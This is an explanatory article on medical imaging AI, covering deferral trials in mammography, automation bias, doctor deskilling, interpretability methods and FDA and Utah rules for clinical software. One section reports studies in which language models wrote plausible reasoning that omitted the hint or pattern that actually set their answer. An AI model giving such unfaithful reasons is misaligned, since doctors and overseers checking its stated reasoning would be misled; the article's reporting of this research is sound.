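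Poor calibration is easy to overlook because the software may still rank the scans correctly. If it understates every probability by a factor of four, the scans stay in the same order. A test that checks only the order will not detect the error, but the automatic threshold will be in the wrong place.

The NHS evaluation had a similar problem. After testing Google's software on old scans, the researchers ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the earlier data that the thresholds needed recalibrating. The researchers were right to check this before using the software in patients' care. A hospital that buys such a system should probably expect to do the same, and to repeat the check when it changes its scanners.

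### What the studies let software decide

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, was an early attempt to apply deferral to medical images. It leaves the diagnostic software unchanged. From the software's scores, clinicians' opinions and true diagnoses in past cases, it learns which scores justify accepting the software's answer, and it passes the other cases to a clinician. On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

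Deferral also reduced false positives on chest X-rays for tuberculosis by 5% to 15%, but with only three of the five commercial products tested. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule could have significantly improved the results. A deferral rule is useful only if the software's score indicates which scans the software reads better than the doctor and which it reads worse.

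These results were calculated from records, and no patient's treatment depended on CoDoC. Google DeepMind described the settings as "hypothetical". The calculation depends on the assumption that clinicians would have given the same opinions if they had received only the cases that the software passed on, which would have been a much smaller and less typical set of scans.

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, tested software with working radiologists at 12 sites, covering 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, Vara MG, came from Vara, a German company listed among the authors' affiliations. It tagged 56.7% of the scans as "normal" and rated another 1.5% suspicious enough to trigger a "safety net". For these, the radiologist first read the scan without help. If they judged it unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.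 The other 42% or so had neither a tag nor an alert.

These groups resemble the three bands in the worked example, but radiologists still read every scan, and the software could not clear or recall anyone by itself. PRAIM therefore tested what happens when software advises radiologists who keep control of the decisions.

After adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

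The results depended heavily on the adjustment. Before it, the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Radiologists chose whether to use the new viewer for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged scans in the new viewer and then switched to their old one for the rest, partly because the old one had better tools for suspicious cases. This badly skewed the comparison, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to combinations of radiologist and scan that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Several checks supported this method, including one that looked for an effect where none should exist and found almost none, but the evidence is still weaker than random assignment would have given.

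The safety net shows more clearly what the software contributed. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts after initially judging a scan unsuspicious. They changed their minds about 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. At least 9% of the scans with an alert therefore showed a cancer, and the true share may be higher because nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the rejected alerts. With the costs in the worked example, a chance of cancer above 5.3% is enough for the software to recall the woman without asking the radiologist again.

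Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. This is the most important result for deferral but the least tested, because no woman was actually cleared by the software alone. Radiologists might also behave differently if they saw only scans that the software had not tagged as normal.

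Detecting more cancers can lead to needless treatment. More than half of the additional cancers found in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some of these would never have harmed the woman. A penalty of 1000 for every missed cancer is too high for these cases.

### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided the problem of self-selection by randomly assigning 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each scan with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that the software also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists.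 In the other group, two radiologists read each scan without the software.

MASAI therefore let software decide whether a scan needed a second reader, although at least one radiologist still read every scan. The results are good evidence that software can replace the second reading of low-risk scans, but they do not show that it can replace the first. They also cannot separate the effect of the new reading rule from that of the highlighting, since the same women got both.

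With the software, radiologists had 44% less screen reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The final results cover interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Their rate is a better test than the detection rate, because detecting more harmless growths would not reduce it. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it.

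This 12% difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, but AusDoc's headline treats it as an established reduction. The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was "non-inferior", meaning no more than 20% worse, a margin fixed in advance. The 18% limit is just inside that margin, so the trial met its aim.

The other results favour the software. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% with standard double reading, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which makes it less likely that the software was mainly finding harmless growths. The software group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues do not claim that these differences are statistically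 reliable.

The benefit to patients is still uncertain, as a rough calculation from these rates shows. Each group had almost 53,000 women, so the rates amount to about 82 interval cancers in the software group and 93 in the other. The sensitivities then imply that screening found about 338 and 262 cancers respectively. Screening therefore found about 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only about 11 fewer in the following two years. Most of the other 65 or so may have been cancers that the next screening would have caught, in which case the women gained earlier treatment. Some may never have caused trouble, and researchers can't determine how many from two years of follow-up.

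Other studies replaced one reader completely. In ScreenTrustCAD, as Eisemann and colleagues summarise it, software plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. The NHS evaluation simulated the same arrangement and estimated that it would cut reading time by 32%. But the software and the radiologist disagreed more often than two radiologists do, so a third expert had to settle more cases, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*. Some of the second reader's work may therefore move to the third.

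### A doctor who has already seen the answer

In the worked example, the doctor catches 85% of cancers regardless of the software's assessment, which is doubtful if the doctor sees that assessment first. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment by asking radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, and radiologists gave the correct rating far less often with these than with correct ones. The most experienced radiologists were misled least, but their accuracy fell too.

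An experiment can exaggerate the effect, because no patient's health depends on the answer and wrong suggestions may be more common than in a clinic. It can also understate the effect, because a radiologist who has agreed with the software thousands of times has more reason to trust it than one who first used it that morning.

PRAIM offers weak evidence that something similar happens in practice. Radiologists who used the software spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal", compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Much of this difference is sensible, since easy scans take less time. However, among scans tagged as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the group read with the software (20 in 154,891) and 2.3 per 10,000 in the group read without it (25 in 107,164).

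If the tag had made no difference and the scans were equally difficult, radiologists with the software should have found about 36 of these cancers, so the tag may have led them to overlook about 16. The numbers are small, and the radiologists' habit of switching viewers could also explain the difference. Even if the tag caused all 16 misses, they would be far fewer than the 204 cancers found after the safety net's alerts.

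The timing of the software's advice probably matters. The safety net appears only after the radiologist has formed an opinion, so it can prompt a second look at a scan judged normal without leading the radiologist to dismiss a suspected cancer. The "normal" tag appears before the reading and carries that risk. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that such tags may exploit automation bias, and they see a benefit in this because radiologists are less likely to recall healthy women. The same bias would make radiologists less likely to notice a cancer that the software had missed. If software is going to label scans as normal, it might be better either to rely on it alone for scans that score below a tested threshold or to hide the label until the radiologist has finished. A 16-second reading by someone who already knows the expected answer costs money and may catch few of the software's mistakes.

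### Do doctors lose the skill?

Using software could also affect how well doctors perform without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes them.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and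 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The figure for examinations with the software on was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without it in the same months but no better than the doctors had achieved before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of detection software because the doctors in the comparison group had already grown used to it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used such software before.

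There are serious objections to the study's design. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), pointed out that doctors might find fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether this happened.

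The patients may also have differed. Those examined afterwards were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop. They could not adjust for everything, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The rate fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which tends to happen by chance alone after an unusually good period.

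It is also unclear how much harm the drop would do, if it was real. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063). This suggests that the missing growths were mostly less advanced, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

"Deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the doctors seem more likely to have paid less attention than to have lost their skill. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months, particularly if they still work without the software on some days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such systems become less motivated and focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with the software on, and another in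 which doctors were worse at finding cancers on mammograms when they expected software to help.

A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. The rates for experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced.

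Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. Their trial is not conclusive, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and doctors may have improved with practice over the months. Even so, for experienced doctors the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were between 24% lower and 12% higher than at the start. The Polish study's adjusted estimate, a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, lies outside that range, though one study counted polyps and the other adenomas.

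Software may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with the software later did better when performing colonoscopies themselves, but the study included only six doctors. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

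Loss of skill would also change which scans the software should refer to a doctor. If the whole Polish drop came from missed adenomas, the doctors' sensitivity fell by about a fifth. The same fall would reduce the sensitivity of the radiologist in the worked example from 85% to about 67%. The software should then clear scans alone up to a cancer probability of 0.22% instead of 0.18%, and recall patients alone above 2.5% instead of 5.3%. The doctor would see fewer scans, get less practice and perhaps become worse still, which would justify handing even more to the software. Each adjustment would be correct given the doctor's skill at the time, but the hospital could end up with nobody able to take over when the software failed. Regular sessions without the software might prevent this, though the drop in detection in the Polish study occurred in such sessions.

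### Approving software to read alone

For narrow tasks, regulators have approved some software to read images without a doctor. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the CE mark that allows a medical device to be sold in Europe. It is a real case of the lowest band in the worked example, since it reports by itself on chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

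A clinic cannot have fewer radiologists read a scan just because its software is certified. Vara MG had a CE mark during PRAIM, but as a tool to display and pre-sort mammograms for radiologists. A binding national guideline also requires two radiologists to read each scan in Germany's screening programme. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when software may replace human double reading, after an assessment of the risks, benefits and legal implications. Someone would also have to decide who is responsible if the software misses a cancer on a scan that no doctor saw.

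Approval would have to cover a product that keeps changing. Vara MG was updated ten times during PRAIM, and three of those updates changed the AI models. Any of these could have shifted the threshold for "normal" from the level set in testing. Radiologists can currently notice such a shift because they read the scans anyway. If they stopped, missed cancers would be found only when women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening, up to two years later.

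A clinic could have radiologists read a random sample of the scans the software had cleared, but the sample would need to be very large. Across both groups in PRAIM, radiologists found only 45 cancers among 262,055 scans tagged as normal. If they checked 5% of those scans, they would read about 13,000 over almost 20 months and could expect to find two cancers. If an update doubled the number of cancers the software missed, they would find about four, and the increase could easily be due to chance.

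## Unexplained diagnoses: can a doctor tell when a neural network is wrong?

In the mid-1990s, an American research project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

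A less accurate model, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's own account. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Sending asthmatics home because a model predicted a low risk of death would have deprived them of the treatment that kept their risk low.

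The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected that, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients, but it feared that the networks contained other dangerous patterns that nobody knew to look for. They might also have rated pregnant women as low risk, for example, because aggressive treatment had kept their death rate low. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. On one set of patients it had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the networks. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing a single number.

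An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test had received the same care as those in the training data. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that such a model is good enough for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. It predicts who will die under existing care, which is what the insurer wants to know, but a hospital deciding whom to treat needs to know who would die without that care.

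Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that didn't give up accuracy. It has the form

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a starting value, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. On 14,199 patients from the original project, it had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma curve again pointed the wrong way, and a doctor could redraw it. The curves also exposed suspicious drops in risk for chronic lung disease and chest pain, and an odd one for heart rate, which 91% of patients had recorded as zero because the data used zero for "normal or not measured".

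### A shortcut in chest X-rays

An X-ray reaches the network as tens of thousands of brightness values rather than named features like "asthma", and a curve for any one of those values would mean nothing to a doctor. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed that such a network can pick up other patterns instead of disease.

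A network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the others. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

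A separate network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, partly by using the labels that mark a patient's left and right sides. To test whether the pneumonia network used the same clues, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. When it was roughly ten times as common at one of them, the network did better on images from the training hospitals, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The original network had an AUC of only 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. Much of its apparent skill had come from telling the two hospitals apart, which doesn't help a doctor who already knows where the patient is.

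### What an explanation would have to do

Suppose a doctor gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a network gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated (the figures are invented). In 100 cases, they will disagree on about 26, and the network will be right in 18 of those and the doctor in eight. A doctor who knows nothing else should accept the network's answer every time, even though this will lead to eight avoidable errors. An explanation of the network's answer is useful if it helps the doctor identify those eight cases.

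When the doctor and the network disagree, a warning sign such as a heat map that lights up outside the lungs should make the doctor override the network only if, among these disagreements, the sign appears more than 18/8, or 2.25, times as often when the network is wrong as when it is right. An explanation that looks sensible fails this test if it looks equally sensible when the network is wrong.

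### How heat maps and Shapley values work

A gradient heat map shows which pixels would change the network's output if they changed slightly. For each pixel i, with brightness xᵢ, the software computes the gradient

∂s/∂xᵢ

where s is the network's output for the diagnosis. If brightening a pixel by a very small amount raises s by 0.03 times that amount, the gradient is 0.03. The software does not have to alter the pixels one by one, because the method that engineers use to train the network, which works backwards through the layers, gives every gradient in one pass. It then colours the pixels with the largest gradients.

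A gradient-based saliency map shows which parts of an image affected the network's output but not why, and it can miss the most important parts. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), where a and b measure two signs of pneumonia and both equal 1. The output is then 1, and a slight change to either sign leaves it at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, so the map shows neither sign even though the diagnosis depends entirely on them.

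Some refinements of the method are worse than the plain version. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which destroyed what the networks had learned. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but some popular variants barely did. Those variants must have been tracing edges in the image more than anything the network had learned.

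Shapley values suit data with named features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the features are the team and the prediction is the winnings. The value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when it knows only the features in S. In words, add the features one at a time, note how much the prediction moves when i joins, and average this over every possible order.

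Here is an invented example with two features:

| What the model knows | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the patient | 10% |
| Has asthma | 6% |
| Is 85 years old | 20% |
| Has asthma and is 85 years old | 12% |

If asthma comes first, it lowers the risk by 4 points, from 10% to 6%. If it comes second, it lowers the risk by 8 points, from 20% to 12%. Asthma's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −6 points. Age raises the risk by 10 points if it comes first and by 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is +8 points. The two values add up to +2 points, the difference between this patient's 12% risk and the starting 10%.

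The pneumonia team would have noticed the asthma pattern from a value of −6. They could not have learned from it whether asthma or intensive care protects people, because the value describes the model and not the disease. The value also doesn't show that asthma counts for twice as much in the older patient. Computing the values takes some guesswork too. To find the prediction when only asthma is known, the software has to fill in the patient's age, and drawing ages from all patients may give a different answer from drawing them only from asthmatics. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion sets, so software has to approximate the values unless the model has a structure that simplifies the calculation.

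### The 2023 experiment

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians reject a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

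The participants first judged two cases without a model, to set a baseline, and then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model. For the other three, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. They also randomly assigned 226 participants to receive heat maps and 231 to receive none.

| What the participants saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% (points) | 95% confidence interval |
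|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, which could easily be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). They were meant to make the bias easy to notice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that, for the model biased by age, they highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of old age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

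The experiment was an online survey whose participants were younger than average and probably had little practice reading heat maps. The interval is also consistent with a benefit of up to seven points. But if clinicians miss a warning this crude, a subtler one is unlikely to help them much.

The standard model helped clinicians much less than the biased model harmed them. With heat maps, clinicians would make fewer errors on average as long as fewer than about a third of their cases triggered the bias, since 4.4/(4.4 + 9.1) is 33%. But the average hides differences between patients. If the bias concerns age, nearly all the extra errors fall on patients over 80.

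Heat maps don't seem to add much to a good model either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

### When a language model gives wrong advice

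A language model can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which a doctor might find easier to check than a heat map. *Trust or Verify?* (2025) is the protocol of a randomised trial that tested what doctors do when those sentences are wrong. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI each received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

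Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that doctors given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points below the 84.9% of the group given correct advice, and 18 points lower on the leading diagnosis. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial isolates the effect of the errors, and Patel is wrong to attribute the gap to "AI exposure". Because no third group worked alone, the trial can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than doctors with none. It does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to choose whether to consult ChatGPT were not enough to protect doctors from the errors.

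However, seeing a system's answers and sources can help doctors answer more accurately. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians a system that answers questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians answered each question alone, saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

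When the system was wrong and physicians had been right, their view of the citations made a great difference. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random, so the questions with convincing wrong answers may have been harder. Following a supported answer was also sensible on the whole, since the system was right about 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found at least one citation supportive. When a citation seemed to support a right answer and the physician had been wrong, physicians corrected themselves in 93 of 121 cases. Supportive citations were more common with right answers than wrong ones, but physicians who relied on them still gave up 15 correct answers.

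In pathology, where the expert can look at the tissue directly, the results are mixed:

- *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a wrong prediction to a patient's detriment in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the harm amounts to about 10% of its errors, which is a fairer measure of how well the pathologists caught them.
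- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, while correct advice repaired a wrong one in only 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Doctors also reject good advice. The physicians in Chanda's study stuck to a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases in which the system had the right one. *AI Consilium* (2026), summarising several randomised trials, notes that doctors working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone. Doctors need to know which answers to doubt, because a hospital that responded to automation bias by simply urging them to be more sceptical could lose as many correct diagnoses as it saved.

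### Whether written reasons are the real ones

A language model's written reasons would help a doctor tell when it is wrong if they showed how it reached its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether they do by giving models several worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A, and then a new question. The models chose A more often, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern.

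Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, ran a similar experiment in 2025 with models that write out long reasoning before answering. They added a hint about the answer to each question. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning usually did not mention it. Neither study used clinical cases, and newer models may behave differently, but the experiments show that fluent reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

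A doctor can still use the reasons a model gives, even if the model did not rely on them. If it writes that the patient's potassium is dangerously high, the doctor can check the laboratory result. Checking the stated reasons catches false facts and bad arguments, but it does not catch an influence the model leaves out, such as the hospital an X-ray came from in Zech's study or the patient's age in Jabbour's experiment, because the reasons the model does give can all be true.

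### Should medicine insist on readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasons that a separate explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the doctor will not know which. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. The pneumonia results support her on this point, since the interpretable model did slightly better than the opaque ones Caruana and colleagues tested.

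Her position is harder to defend for images. Her group has built networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, so that a doctor can see which earlier case the network matched. But two patches that the network treats as similar may look alike to the doctor for a different reason. Being able to read a model also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices with a model's help, those who could see how it worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

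The philosopher Alex John London rejects the demand for explanations altogether. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand lithium. In his view, evidence that a treatment works for a given purpose justifies its use, and the same should go for a diagnostic model. The asthma rule seems to count against this view, because that model would have passed its accuracy test. London's supporters can reply that this was the wrong test, and that a trial in which doctors admitted or discharged patients on the model's advice would have revealed the danger, as trials do with drugs.

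That reply is sound in principle, but it requires a trial, and in this case some patients with asthma might have died before the trial revealed what a readable rule showed without one. Validation results can also stop applying, because a network's accuracy, unlike aspirin's effect, can change when a clinic buys a new scanner. Zech's network was accurate at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but the published figure would have misled a hospital in Indiana that relied on it.

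Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share London's preference for validation. They call current explanation methods a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients, because people tend to read a heat map charitably. If the bright area covers something medically relevant, the doctor assumes the network used it as a doctor would. They think such methods can still help developers audit a model.

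Jabbour's results fit that view better than the hope that doctors will catch errors one patient at a time. The distinction between auditing a model and judging a single prediction also explains why the pneumonia story seems to contradict them. A team found the asthma rule by examining the whole model, with doctors present who knew how hospitals treated asthmatics, and had until the next meeting to think about it. When the data are tables of named features, a readable model makes auditing easy and seems to lose little accuracy, so hospitals should probably prefer one. For images, they have to rely more on testing the network with their own patients, and they should not treat a heat map as a substitute for that testing.

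### The FDA's independent-review test

In the US, this dispute affects which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as records and guidelines, it must support a professional's decision without replacing it, and it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation.

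Networks that read X-rays fail the criterion on images, so they count as devices no matter how good their heat maps are. The independent-review criterion matters for software that works from a patient's records. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating what information the software uses, describing in plain language how they built and tested it, and showing which patients the data came from. The output should also show the doctor which relevant facts are missing or unexpected for this patient. Developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

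One of the agency's examples, similar to the breast screening cases, is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a performance summary. It still fails the agency's test, because the doctor can't see which inputs it used, whether the training cases resemble the doctor's own patients, or which variables drove the recommendation. Shapley values could identify those variables, subject to their limits.

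Software that fails the test may still be sold, but it is regulated as a device and may need review before sale. A developer can therefore either show doctors the basis of the advice or accept regulation, which is roughly a compromise between Rudin and London. The compromise is weaker than it looks, because the FDA clears many devices for their similarity to existing ones without requiring a trial that measures whether patients do better.

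Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, fails the test automatically. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's output, and that automation bias grows under time pressure. The test therefore takes account of how much time a person has to respond, as a rule for handing over control of a car must. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency moved this limit from one criterion to another in 2026 without saying when a decision counts as time-critical. In the guidance's examples, a program that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours remains under the agency's oversight, while one that predicts long-term risk from ordinary measurements may not.

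The 2026 revision also loosens the FDA's approach to software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options. The guidance treats such software as directing the professional, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made these changes without seeking public comment, and that its commissioner presented them as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". A single answer gives a doctor less to compare than a list does, so more now depends on the independent review.

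The criterion is whether a doctor could review the basis of a recommendation. Jabbour's participants could, but most of the harm from the biased model remained. The guidance says that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion. Those tests would be a good place to include some wrong recommendations and count how many of them doctors reject, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

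## Utah's automated prescription renewals

The FDA wrote its independent-review test for software that advises a doctor, but Utah is trying out software that would replace the doctor in one routine decision, whether to renew a patient's existing prescription. The state announced the programme, which it runs with the New York company Doctronic, on 6 January 2026. In August a doctor was still approving every renewal, but the plan is to withdraw the doctors in stages until the software sends most renewals straight to the pharmacy.

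### What the software asks

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. Doctronic's chatbot may renew any of 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The list includes statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, and tablets for blood pressure and diabetes. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

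According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. This seems overstated, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memo describes kidney tests as relevant.

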